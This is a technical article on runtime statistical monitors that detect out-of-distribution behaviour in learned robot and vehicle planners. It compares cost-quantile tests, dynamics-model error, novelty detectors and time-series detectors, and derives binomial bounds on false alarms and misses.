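# Runtime statistical monitoring of learned planners for out-of-distribution behaviour

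## Learned planners, trajectory costs and the monitoring problem

A learned planner is a program that chooses a robot's or vehicle's future actions using at least one component fitted to data. That component may forecast how nearby cars will move, model how the machine responds to its own commands, or map camera images directly to steering. Learned planners tend to do well in situations that resemble their data but can fail in others, often without any outward sign. A runtime monitor is a second program that runs alongside the planner while the machine operates. It raises an alarm when something looks wrong, so that a fallback (a simpler or more cautious controller) can take over.

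Engineers also test and verify planners before deployment, but a safety proof holds only as long as its assumptions do. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, gives the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the ocean floor. The proof assumes that the vehicle responds to commands roughly as its model predicts, and that its perception software measures distances to within a fixed error. A strong current can break the first assumption, and murky water can break the second. The vehicle may then hit an obstacle despite the proof.

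*Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a paper on monitoring driving systems, lists several kinds of monitor for such failures: formal limits on safe motion, checks of the planned path against the predicted motion of other road users, detectors of unfamiliar input, and probes of the planner's internal activations. Statistical monitors of trajectory cost instead compare the cost that the planner's own models predicted for a stretch of behaviour with its actual cost.

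### One planning cycle

Suppose an autonomous car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway, with a hatchback slightly ahead in the middle lane. The car replans twice a second. Each time, its software goes through a cycle that *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting.

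Perception software turns the sensor readings into a state estimate, which gives the positions and speeds of the two vehicles and the positions of the lane markings. A predictor trained on recorded traffic uses the recent history of those estimates to produce a range of possible futures for the hatchback, which keeps its lane in most of them. The planner generates candidate plans for the car (hold speed, slow down, move over), simulates each one against the predicted futures, and scores it. It picks the plan with the lowest score, carries out only the beginning, then takes new readings and repeats the process.

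A rollout is one such run over a fixed horizon, whether the planner simulates it or the machine executes it. The horizon is usually short. *CLOVER* (2026), a driving planner, plans 4 seconds ahead in half-second steps, so each of its rollouts consists of eight future positions and headings.

The trajectory cost is a number that measures how bad a stretch of behaviour is for the task, and higher is worse. In many systems, designers write the cost by hand. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested their monitor on a planner whose cost is a weighted sum of seven terms: time to collision, distance to other road users, distance to the goal, distance from a reference path, speed relative to the limit, passenger comfort, and driving against the direction of the lane. The weights determine how much progress the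 planner will give up for a metre of clearance, and a monitor that uses the cost makes the same trade-off.

Other planners implement the same components differently. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a robot plans inside a learned video model, and the cost is the distance between the model's representation of the scene at the end of the plan and its representation of a goal image. *WM-Quant* (2026) describes a common search method for such models, which samples many action sequences, keeps the few with the lowest cost, samples again around those, and repeats. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) describes how end-to-end driving planners typically generate a set of candidate trajectories, score each one and return the one with the highest score, which is equivalent to minimising a cost equal to the negative of the score.

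Since the predictor yields many futures, a single plan has a predicted cost for each one, and these costs form the predicted cost distribution. Some planners already use the whole distribution. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes one that optimises its safety, comfort and efficiency terms against a full set of sampled futures. As the horizon passes, the car can also compute the observed cost by applying the same cost function to what its sensors recorded. If the hatchback keeps its lane, the observed cost should fall within the typical range of the predicted distribution. If it cuts in, the clearance and the time to collision shrink, and the observed cost is higher than nearly all the predicted ones. The observed cost is itself an estimate, since a motorcycle that the cameras missed adds nothing to it, however close the motorcycle passes.

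### What "out of distribution" means

The training distribution is the process that generated the planner's data, including which roads, weather and drivers appeared and how often. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) write it as a probability distribution over inputs and correct outputs, and the deployment conditions as a second distribution. Data are out of distribution (OOD) when they come from a distribution that differs from the training one. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when a vision model trained on daytime images runs at night. The relation between inputs and outputs can also change, as when a drone's motors wear and the same command no longer produces the same motion.

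No precise definition of OOD is generally accepted, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, and many authors leave theirs implicit. Hodge and colleagues use a broad one, which they illustrate with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. Their definition covers a Chinese sign, a European sign so rare that it appears in only a few training images, and a sign that the training data covered but the model failed to learn. All three are a problem for the detector, but under the narrower definition only the Chinese sign is OOD, because the training distribution produces the other two.

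Under the narrower definition, OOD is a property of the source of the data, so a monitor cannot identify it from a single scene. One cut-in could come from ordinary motorway traffic or from a city where drivers cut in all day.

### Novel input, wrong prediction, worse performance

Engineers may say that a planner "went out of distribution" when the input was unlike the training data, when the prediction was wrong, or when the planner performed worse, meaning its trajectory cost rose. These are different faults, and each can occur without the others in the motorway example.

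| What happens beside the car | Novel input | Wrong prediction | Worse performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A three-wheeled van of a kind absent from the training data keeps its lane, as forecast | Yes | No | No |
| The hatchback moves away into the left-hand lane | No | Yes | No |
| The predictor forecasts the cut-in, but traffic hems the car in and it has to brake hard | No | No | Yes |
| The hatchback cuts in against the forecast | No | Yes | Yes |
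| Snow covers the lane markings and the hatchback drifts across, against the forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The predictor outputs a distribution over possible futures, so its prediction counts as wrong here when what happened had a low probability in that distribution.

The pair in which the hatchback moves away or cuts in follows an illustration by Farid and colleagues, who want a monitor to react only to the vehicle that enters the car's lane. In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) ranked 96 simulated driving scenes of 20 seconds each by displacement error and by regret. Displacement error is the average distance between where the predictor put other vehicles and where they went, and regret measures how much better the car could have acted in hindsight. The 20 or so worst scenes by displacement error overlapped only 35% with the worst by regret. In one scene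 with a large error, the predictor kept forecasting a lane change by a vehicle too far away to make any difference to the car. The 35% comes from one predictor in one simulator and may not hold for others, but it is far below the near-total overlap needed to treat prediction error as a stand-in for harm.

The novelty of an input is also only a rough guide to whether a model will fail. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions, because good scores at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based aircraft landing, takes the same view, since a model may handle some OOD inputs and fail on in-distribution ones. Even a broken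 assumption inside the planner's own software sometimes does not matter. The underwater vehicle's proof assumes accurate distances to obstacles, but Ruchkin and colleagues observe that its controller does not use that distance while the vehicle detects no obstacle.

A cost monitor is meant to detect cases where a prediction is wrong and performance is also worse. It should not raise an alarm for the three-wheeled van, or when the predictor forecasts the cut-in and the car still brakes hard. In the second case, the predicted costs were already high. This is correct behaviour for a monitor of predictions, but it doesn't help the passengers, who may want a separate alarm for danger itself. A change of conditions that raises the planner's expected cost is a task-relevant shift.

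### The monitoring problem

At each time step t, the monitor computes a score sₜ from the sensor readings, forecasts, and predicted and observed costs available so far. It raises an alarm at time τ, the first t at which sₜ exceeds a threshold h. If the score never exceeds h, τ is infinite.

Judging whether an alarm is correct requires defining when the problem starts. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, use a changepoint, an unknown step ν after which the errors come from a different distribution; ν is infinite if no change occurs. An alarm at step τ is false if τ < ν and otherwise counts as a detection with delay τ − ν. The monitor misses a change if the run ends or a crash occurs before any alarm.

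Lowering h shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. Guo and Su formalize this trade-off by setting a minimum mean time to a false alarm when nothing changes, then looking for the monitor with the smallest worst-case average delay. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) instead requires that, when old and new data share a distribution, the test raises no alarm with probability at least 1 − ε. The two requirements are not equivalent, because a long average time to a false alarm still permits some runs in which the alarm sounds almost at once.

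These quantities are undefined until the event that begins at ν is specified. If a monitor raises an alarm when the hatchback cuts in on a motorway where cut-ins happen occasionally, the definition of the event determines whether that alarm is correct. It is a false alarm if the event is a change of distribution, because occasional cut-ins are already part of the distribution, but a correct detection if the event is a harmful misprediction. Two evaluations of the same monitor on the same logs could therefore report very different false-positive rates solely because they define the event differently.

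### Quantiles and p-values

A quantile of the predicted costs can serve as the threshold above which an observed cost counts as surprising. The 95% quantile, for example, is the value that 95% of the predicted costs do not exceed. Farid and colleagues use this kind of threshold to define a p-quantile anomaly, which is an observed cost in the worst fraction p of the predicted distribution.

A hypothesis test converts the observed cost's position in the predicted cost distribution into a probability. The null hypothesis, which is the assumption being tested, is that the observed cost is a draw from that distribution. The p-value is the probability of a cost at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation are true.

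Suppose the planner samples 19 futures. In 18 of them the hatchback keeps its lane and the costs run from 2 to 4. In the other it drifts towards the line and the cost is 7. The hatchback then cuts in, and the observed cost is 12. If all 20 costs came from the same source, each would be equally likely to be the largest, so the observed cost would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, and p = 0.05. If the observed cost had been 6, one sampled cost would have been at least as high, giving p = 2/20 = 0.10.

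The general formula for the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of sampled costs and k is the number at least as high as the observed one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, argue for it over the common shortcut k/m. The shortcut gives the cost of 12 a p-value of exactly zero, but 19 samples can't prove that such a cost is impossible. It also produces too many false alarms. With 20 samples and an alarm whenever k/m is at most 0.05, a correct model sets off the alarm in 2 checks out of 21, or 9.5%, instead of the intended 5%.

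That intended 5% is the nominal alarm rate, the probability that a single check raises an alarm when the model is correct. At two checks a second, it produces 360 false alarms an hour, too many for any driver or fallback controller.

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the predictor is right, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that the predictor has a 5% chance of being right (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found misreadings of this sort even among people with advanced statistical training. The mistake matters for a monitor because most of its alarms can be false. Suppose that the predictor is badly wrong in 1 check out of 1,000 and that the monitor catches every such case. At a nominal alarm rate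 of 5%, it also raises about 50 false alarms for each real one, so only about 2% of its alarms are real.

### What a cost alarm is evidence of

A low p-value is evidence against the whole set of assumptions behind it but, as Greenland and colleagues stress, does not identify which one failed. When the observed cost of the cut-in is far above the predictions, the predictor may have mispredicted the hatchback's motion, the perception system may have mislocated the hatchback, or the car may have departed from the plan whose costs it sampled. Such departures are routine in a system that replans twice a second. Farid and colleagues concede that the observed cost need not come from the predicted distribution. They expect the two to agree only when the predictor makes few harmful errors and the car stays close to its original plan.

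A cost alarm is therefore evidence that the planner's model and the world disagree in a way that raises the cost. Concluding that the planner is outside its training distribution takes a further inference, which is often poor because rare events inside the distribution also cause alarms. Suppose a cut-in has a 2% chance and the predictor gives it 2%. When a cut-in happens, the observed cost falls in the worst 2% of the predicted distribution and trips a 5% threshold, even though the model was correct and the traffic was normal.

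Recorded traffic contains many such episodes. Guo and Su found that prediction errors on ordinary driving data alternate between a low mode and a high mode, and that on highways abrupt manoeuvres such as cut-ins and braking waves typically trigger the high mode. They estimated the chance of switching modes from one step to the next at 0.15 to 0.32 in highway scenes and roughly 0.5 to 0.9 in urban ones. All of this counts as in-distribution, and they designed their detector to account for it.

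Nakamura and colleagues describe the opposite case. They trained a predictor on real driving data, ran it among simulated drivers, and applied the cost-quantile test of Farid and colleagues, which flagged every scene. They hypothesize that the simulated drivers behaved so differently from the real ones that predicted and observed outcomes no longer matched in any scene. If so, the alarms reflected a genuine shift but couldn't identify the scenes in which a misprediction had hurt the car's performance. Telling the two cases apart requires a run of scenes, because alarms in scene after scene are unlikely on a road where only one hatchback in fifty cuts in.

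## Choosing the signal to monitor

A runtime monitor can track signals other than trajectory cost. In the motorway example, it could check whether the camera images resemble the training images, whether several copies of the predictor make similar predictions about the hatchback, or whether the car itself moved as its dynamics model predicted. These signals need different data and miss different changes. Most of the experiments that compare them come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy (a rule that maps observations to actions) by trial and error to maximise reward, which is cost with the sign reversed.

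### What each signal measures

A novelty detector scores how far an input lies from the training data. One such score, the Mahalanobis distance, is the distance from the average training input, scaled by how much inputs normally vary in each direction. A score based on kernel density estimation is high when few training examples lie near the input. These methods need only a record of normal inputs, and they produce a score before the machine acts. They suit covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct response to each input does not. Hodge and colleagues list causes such as a blurred camera, more fog than the designers anticipated, and a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system works in Fahrenheit. A novelty detector has no information about what happens after the input arrives, so it misses a car that looks ordinary but then cuts in. Input-confidence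 detectors are similar, but they use the planner network's confidence in its chosen output and treat low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar input.

Ensemble disagreement requires several models, each fitted to a different random resample of the same data. The models give similar predictions where data were plentiful and tend to diverge where data were sparse. The score is the average squared distance of the M predictions from their mean, (1/M) Σ‖ŷₘ − ȳ‖². It doesn't depend on the actual outcome, so the monitor can compute it before the outcome is observed. However, if a change leaves the inputs familiar, the models still agree, even when they are all wrong.

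The error of a next-state prediction reflects the outcome of an action. A dynamics model forecasts the next state from the current state and action, and the monitor measures how far off the forecast was. This catches worn motors or a heavier payload within a few steps if the effect is large, but it doesn't identify the cause. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) distinguish between reaching states that the machine rarely met in training and a change in how the environment responds to the same actions. They point out that a detector built for changed responses cannot identify unfamiliar states as the cause.

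Monitoring trajectory cost requires a cost function that the machine can evaluate from its own sensors, and a reference to compare the result with. The signal responds to anything that makes the behaviour worse, and to nothing else.

### Task-relevant shift and the drone experiments

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, gave this idea a formal definition. An environment E is everything outside the robot that affects a rollout, such as the layout of obstacles or the wind. C_E(π) is the cost, between 0 and 1, that policy π incurs in E over a fixed horizon. Training environments come from a distribution D and test environments from D′. C_D(π) and C_D′(π) are the expected costs under each. The shift from D to D′ is task-relevant if

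C_D′(π) > C_D(π).

If the expected cost stays the same or falls, the test environments count as within distribution, even if they look nothing like the training ones. Whether a shift is relevant depends on the policy and the cost function, so retraining the robot or changing a weight in the cost can make a harmless shift relevant. The definition also uses only the average cost. Suppose every training flight costs 0.3, and in new conditions seven flights out of eight cost 0.2 while the eighth crashes and costs 1. The expected cost is still 0.3, so the new conditions count as within distribution.

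Farid and colleagues ran an early test of the idea on a small drone that flies between cylindrical obstacles. Its policy takes a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance, and picks one of several pre-recorded manoeuvres. The cost of a flight is max(0, 1 − d/500), where d is the drone's closest approach to an obstacle in millimetres, so it is 0 if the drone stays at least half a metre from every obstacle and 1 if it collides.

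A simulation experiment compared the cost-based tests with two input-confidence detectors. The cost-based tests check whether the average cost of ten flights exceeds a statistical bound on the expected training cost. One confidence detector uses the highest probability that the policy's network assigns to any manoeuvre, and the other uses the network's highest raw score before it converts scores to probabilities. On a layout of four randomly placed obstacles, the expected cost was only 0.02 below the training value. The probability detector flagged 100% of the ten-flight test sets and the raw-score detector flagged 98.6%, while the cost-based tests flagged 0.1%. The confidence detectors also raised alarms in environments clearly easier than the training ones, where the expected cost was 0.3 lower.

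Some of that gap may come from how readily each method raises an alarm. The confidence detectors exceeded the 5% limit on false alarms even for fresh environments from the training distribution, while the cost-based tests often returned "unknown" when the test and training costs were close. When the expected cost rose slightly, the confidence detectors flagged more of the test sets than the cost-based tests did. Monitoring cost therefore produces far fewer alarms about harmless changes but loses some sensitivity to small deteriorations.

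The same policy then flew a real drone, ten flights per setting, with a fan blowing at up to about 5 metres a second. Wind doesn't appear in a depth image, so the policy's output didn't reflect it and neither confidence detector could have responded. But the wind pushed the drone closer to obstacles. The evidence from the cost-based tests grew with the wind speed, and both tests raised an alarm at the fan's full setting. Neither raised an alarm with the fan off, although the policy had learned entirely in simulation. Neither raised one when Farid and colleagues narrowed the gaps between obstacles to make the task harder. The p-value bound for the narrower gaps was 0.19, well above the 0.05 threshold for an alarm, so either ten flights were too few or the change raised the cost only slightly.

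The study didn't include a monitor of next-state error, which would probably have detected the wind too, and sooner, because wind pushes the drone off its predicted path before the drone nears an obstacle.

### PEDM: next-state error, step by step

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known monitor of this kind, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM).

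1. The designer runs the trained policy in its normal environment, records every state, action and next state, and sets part of the record aside for validation.
2. Five neural networks learn from the rest, each from its own random resample. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every variable of the next state.
3. At runtime, after each action, the monitor draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all.
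4. It computes the mean squared difference between each of these samples and the next state that the sensors report, then combines the 1,000 errors into one score.
5. It raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold set from the validation data.

The variances account for randomness in the system, and the differences between the five networks account for gaps in what they learned. How the monitor combines the errors affects its sensitivity. For example, if it takes the smallest of the 1,000 errors, the score stays low as long as one sample is close to the true value.

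Haider and colleagues expect a monitor to raise an alarm when a severe disturbance degrades the policy's performance, but not when a minor one leaves performance unchanged. PEDM's score contains no term for performance, so it can separate the two cases only when larger prediction errors happen to accompany greater harm. In a later paper, *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024), they report that harmless unfamiliar events are difficult to tell from unsafe ones in practice, and that standard evaluations can mislead depending on how the evaluator defines an unknown event.

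The monitor can also forecast further ahead. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) tested predictions 1, 10 and 20 steps ahead. A monitor that checks forecasts made Δ steps ahead needs at least Δ steps to detect a change, but a longer horizon gives slow changes more time to show. In the paper's tests, longer horizons helped with a gradually drifting sensor but made little difference on average across all the anomalies.

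### Changes that show only over time

The usual measure for comparing such scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalous steps that score above a threshold against the share of normal steps that do, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. A score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, it doesn't show which threshold to use or how soon an alarm would come.

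Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, object to methods such as PEDM that judge each time step separately. Their example is dust on a robot's camera lens, which gives a run of readings the same systematic error. Each reading may look acceptable on its own even though the sequence is abnormal.

To test this, they trained policies with random noise present, so that noise was part of normal operation. At a random point in each test episode, the noise became correlated over time, so that each noise value partly determined a later one, but the noise's magnitude stayed the same. On a bare noise signal, PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 when each value depended on the one before and 0.50 when it depended on the one two steps back. Its AUROC averaged 0.59 across three control tasks with noise in the observations, and 0.57 across two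 of those tasks with noise in the underlying state.

Their own detector, DEXTER, analyses the last ten steps together. For each state variable it extracts many statistics, including the number of peaks, the median, the correlation between successive values and the frequency content. An isolation forest, which is a collection of random decision trees, then scores them. The trees keep splitting the data until each point stands alone, and points that need few splits count as anomalous. DEXTER averages the scores over all state variables. On the bare noise signal its AUROC was 0.89 and 0.83, and it beat PEDM and two statistical change detectors in 17 of 18 settings with noisy observations and 11 of 12 with a disturbed state. It sometimes won with a low AUROC, which ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 with a disturbed state in Reacher, a simulated robot arm.

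Nasvytis and colleagues also gave both detectors a rule that accumulates scores over the episode. With this rule, DEXTER needed 20 to 28 steps to raise an alarm on the bare noise signal, while PEDM took 200, about the length of an episode. Accumulating scores was not enough for PEDM because its individual scores contained almost no information about the change.

The order reversed for abrupt, severe faults. On Cartpole, a simulated pole-balancing task, PEDM's AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 for severe disturbances and DEXTER's was 0.55 to 0.71. With accumulation, PEDM detected them within 3 steps on average, while DEXTER took at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever either detector does would cover both kinds of change, but it would raise the false alarms of both. Requiring the two to agree would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would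 miss any change that only one detects.

### OOD-RL-Bench

In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew compared a wider range of signals on LunarLander, a simulated landing task with eight state variables and four engine commands. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal trajectories of up to 500 steps each. They then generated 20 perturbed trajectories for each of nine kinds of anomaly, introducing the anomaly a third of the way through the episode.

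Scores often change during a normal landing, so Mittag and colleagues compared each score after the onset with the score at the same step of a matching normal run. One detector, which measures how quickly nearby trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.901 without the matching and 0.539 with it, because its score rises late in every landing.

The table gives averages over the nine anomalies for six of the detectors. The delay is the number of steps from the anomaly's onset to the first alarm, and an episode with no alarm counts as 334 steps. The last column shows the share of normal steps that score above the threshold when it is set to catch 95% of anomalous steps.

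| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean delay (steps) | Normal steps flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 271.9 | 37.8% |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49.2 | 38.4% |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 163.1 | 60.9% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 | 64.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 | 74.3% |
| CUSUM (accumulated deviations) | 0.495 | 145.5 | 80.6% |

PEDM ranked anomalous steps best but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, and many anomalous scores exceeded their normal counterparts without reaching it. PEDM's ranking also improved with larger faults. Its AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.927 as Mittag and colleagues scaled up the lander's movements from the mildest setting to the strongest.

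A single simulated task can show that a signal sometimes fails, but it can't establish a general ranking. PEDM was the best detector when the fault affected only the steps on which the main engine fired, but its AUROC there was only 0.636. The averages give all nine anomalies equal weight. The time-series features reached at least 0.998 on three that corrupt the recorded observations, while PEDM led on one sensor delay and three changes in dynamics, so a different mix could easily reverse the top two. CUSUM accumulates some other quantity, and its 0.495 reflects the quantity chosen here as much as the method. Mittag and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of the benchmark.

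The benchmark also does not show how well any of these signals tracks task-relevant shift. It labels every step after the onset as anomalous, whether or not the landing gets worse. For five of the nine anomalies, the perturbation is applied to the recording once the flight is over, so the landing and its true cost are unchanged. A perfect monitor of task-relevant shift would raise no alarm in those cases, and the benchmark would count each one as a miss.

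### The price of using cost

A cost monitor works only if the machine can measure the cost while it operates. Farid and colleagues assume that the robot has the cost at the end of each rollout. They consider this a fairly mild assumption, since a drone can use the smallest distance its depth sensor reported and a robot arm can check whether it lifted the object. The assumption is less mild when the sensor fails, because a depth sensor that reports every obstacle as farther away than it is will lower the observed cost even as the drone flies towards a wall. Some policies output actions without an explicit cost, so their monitors may have to check something else, such as whether successive sampled action plans stay consistent.

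Cost also tends to give little warning. The drone's cost is zero until the drone comes within 500 millimetres of an obstacle, a distance it would cover in a quarter of a second at 2 metres a second. Doubling the radius doubles the warning time, but then a safe pass at 900 millimetres also adds to the cost. If an arm's cost is 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one, it gives no warning before the first failure. Farid and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest basing detection on predicted costs, so that the robot need not risk failure to detect a change in conditions.

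How much the delay matters depends on the fault. Danesh and Fern chose anomalies that degrade performance without causing an early crash, so that they could test detection before disaster. In their version of LunarLander, the average reward fell from 213.5 to 185.8 with sensor noise and to 81.0 with altered engine power. A cost monitor has time to respond when a lander performs worse over many steps, but it may not when a car cuts in at motorway speed. When there is little time or distance in which to react, an earlier signal such as next-state error can make the machine more cautious while the cost accumulates, but it also leads to more interventions over changes that turn out to be harmless.

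The table compares the signals across five types of change. The drone experiments support the entries for input confidence and cost in the first two rows, and the tests by Nasvytis and colleagues support the next-state entry for correlated noise. Most of the other entries are expectations based on how each score works.

| Type of change | Novelty or input confidence | Ensemble disagreement | Next-state error | Trajectory cost |
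|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar layout, task no harder | Alarm | Alarm if the models take the layout as input | No alarm while the dynamics hold | Almost no alarms |
| Wind that the depth image doesn't show | Miss | Miss until the machine reaches unfamiliar states | Alarm | Alarm once the wind raises the cost |
| Noisy or failed sensor | Alarm | Often an alarm | Alarm if the error is large | Alarm only if behaviour suffers and the cost remains measurable |
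| Noise of the same size becomes correlated over time | Miss unless the score covers several steps | Likely miss | Mostly near chance | Alarm only if the cost rises |
| Familiar-looking vehicles start to cut in | Miss | Likely miss | Alarm if the model covers other vehicles | Alarm when the cut-ins raise the cost, possibly late |

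## Ranking the observed cost among sampled predicted costs

The drone tests compared the average cost of several flights with one expected cost taken from the training flights. In 2022 Farid and colleagues proposed a detector for autonomous vehicles that instead checks how high the observed cost ranks among samples from a predicted cost distribution. The predictor supplies a new distribution for the scene around the car at each planning cycle, so the threshold adapts to the scene. The observed cost must be higher to set off the alarm in dense traffic, where even a good plan has high predicted costs, than on an empty road.

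### The algorithm

The detector looks for p-quantile anomalies, which are observed costs in the worst fraction p of the predicted distribution. It compares the observed cost with samples from that distribution because there is usually no formula for computing the cost at the boundary of the worst fraction. Even when the predictor outputs a mixture of bell curves over future trajectories, the cost function is nonlinear, so the resulting distribution of costs may have no closed form.

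The designer chooses the number of sampled predicted costs, M, and a whole number n from 0 to M − 1. The alarm sounds if at most n of the M samples are higher than the observed cost.

1. The predictor draws M possible futures for each nearby road user.
2. The planner scores its plan against those futures at every time step of the horizon, which gives M predicted costs for each road user at each step.
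3. The detector sorts each set of costs, c_1 ≤ c_2 ≤ … ≤ c_M, and keeps c_(M−n), the (M − n)th smallest, as the threshold for that road user and step.
4. When the step arrives, the car computes the observed cost x from its current estimates of where everything is.
5. If x ≥ c_(M−n) for any road user, the detector raises an alarm and reports which road user caused it.

Suppose M = 59 and the three highest predicted costs for the hatchback, 1.5 seconds ahead, are 6.1, 6.8 and 7.4. The observed cost is 7.0. With n = 0, the threshold is the highest sample, 7.4, and there is no alarm. With n = 1, the threshold drops to 6.8 and the alarm sounds.

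If the monitor checks each time step separately, a brief spike in cost can trigger an alarm even if the rest of the horizon goes well. Checking each road user separately identifies which one the fallback should keep away from. But with ten road users and eight time steps, each plan undergoes 80 checks, any of which can raise a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate over a drive is higher than the rate for a single check.

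The method adds little computation for most driving planners, because they already sample futures and score plans against them. Running the predictor is usually the slowest part of such a system, and the detector reuses both the samples and the costs. It then only has to sort the costs and make one comparison per road user and step. On an 18-core desktop computer, Farid and colleagues measured about 1 millisecond for evaluating the cost functions and less than 0.1 milliseconds for the detector's own computation. They did not modify the predictor. If a planner considered only the single most likely future, the monitor would have to run the predictor M times itself.

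Ties between the observed and predicted costs can cause false alarms. The drone's cost is exactly zero on any flight that keeps well clear of obstacles. If all 59 predicted costs and the observed cost are zero, then x ≥ c_(M−n) is true and the detector raises an alarm. For a cost like this, it is better to raise the alarm only when x > c_(M−n). If the cost varies continuously, ties have probability zero and the two rules agree.

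### Bounds on the two errors

Farid and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds how often the detector errs. In the theorem, "anomaly" means a p-quantile anomaly, the observed cost is fixed, and only the draw of the M samples is random. The false-positive rate is the probability that the samples set off the alarm when the observed cost is not an anomaly, and the false-negative rate is the probability that they fail to set it off when the observed cost is an anomaly.

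For the proof, let q be the probability that a single draw from the predicted distribution exceeds the observed cost x. The value of q isn't available to the detector. A small q means that x is unusually high, and x is a p-quantile anomaly when q is at most p.

Each sample exceeds x with probability q, independently of the others. The number of samples above x therefore follows the binomial distribution Bin(M, q), which is also the distribution of the number of heads in M tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The condition x ≥ c_(M−n) holds exactly when at most n samples exceed x, so

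P(alarm) = P(Bin(M, q) ≤ n) = Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ C(M, i) qⁱ (1 − q)^(M−i),

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M. This probability falls as q rises, because the more likely each sample is to exceed x, the less likely it is that only a few do.

If x is not an anomaly, q is greater than p, and the alarm is less likely than it would be at q = p. This gives

false-positive rate ≤ P(Bin(M, p) ≤ n).

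If x is an anomaly, q is at most p. The detector misses it when n + 1 or more samples exceed x, which is most likely when q is as large as it can be, at q = p. So

false-negative rate ≤ P(Bin(M, p) ≥ n + 1).

The two bounds sum to 1, because a count is either at most n or at least n + 1. Each bound is a worst case, and both worst cases occur at the boundary between normal and anomalous costs. A cost exactly on the boundary either sets off the alarm or doesn't, so reducing the probability of an alarm there increases the probability of no alarm by the same amount.

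For p = 0.05, M = 59 and n = 0, the false-positive bound is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%, and the false-negative bound is 95.15%. Fifty-nine is the smallest number of samples that brings the false-positive bound below 5%, since 58 samples give 5.1%. Raising n to 6 increases the false-positive bound to 97.3% and reduces the false-negative bound to 2.7%. Six is the smallest n that keeps the false-negative bound below 5%, since n = 5 gives 7.4%.

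*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) describes the same overshoot as a weakness of a method Wilks introduced in 1941 for finding a limit that most of a population stays under. His method takes one of the ranked samples as the limit and uses the same binomial sum to compute the probability that it lies above a given quantile. By this calculation, the highest of 59 predicted costs has a 95.15% chance of lying above the true 95% quantile. The detector with n = 0 therefore nearly always sets its threshold too high, so it rarely raises a false alarm at the boundary and nearly always misses an anomaly there.

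The formulas depend only on p, M and n, so a designer can choose the settings without driving data. Farid and colleagues call this data-free calibration. They tested one version with the false-positive bound below 5% and another with the false-negative bound below 5%.

### Costs away from the boundary

Farid and colleagues are only partly right that the inability to make both bounds small is a limitation of their analysis and not of the detector. The 59-sample detector misses a cost with q = 0.05 in 95.15% of cases, and no sharper proof could lower that figure under the same definitions. But there may be few observed costs near the boundary, and the detector does much better on the others. The formula for P(alarm) gives the following probabilities for M = 59.

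| Probability q that a predicted cost exceeds the observed one | Anomaly at p = 0.05? | Alarm probability, n = 0 | Alarm probability, n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | No | less than 0.01% | 3.5% |
| 0.10 | No | 0.2% | 62.3% |
| 0.05 | On the boundary | 4.85% | 97.3% |
| 0.01 | Yes | 55.3% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.001 | Yes | 94.3% | more than 99.9% |

With n = 0, the detector raises an alarm about half the time for a cost with a 1% predicted chance of being exceeded. It becomes reliable when that chance is about 0.1%. With n = 6, it catches nearly every anomaly, but it also raises an alarm more than half the time for costs with a 10% predicted chance of being exceeded.

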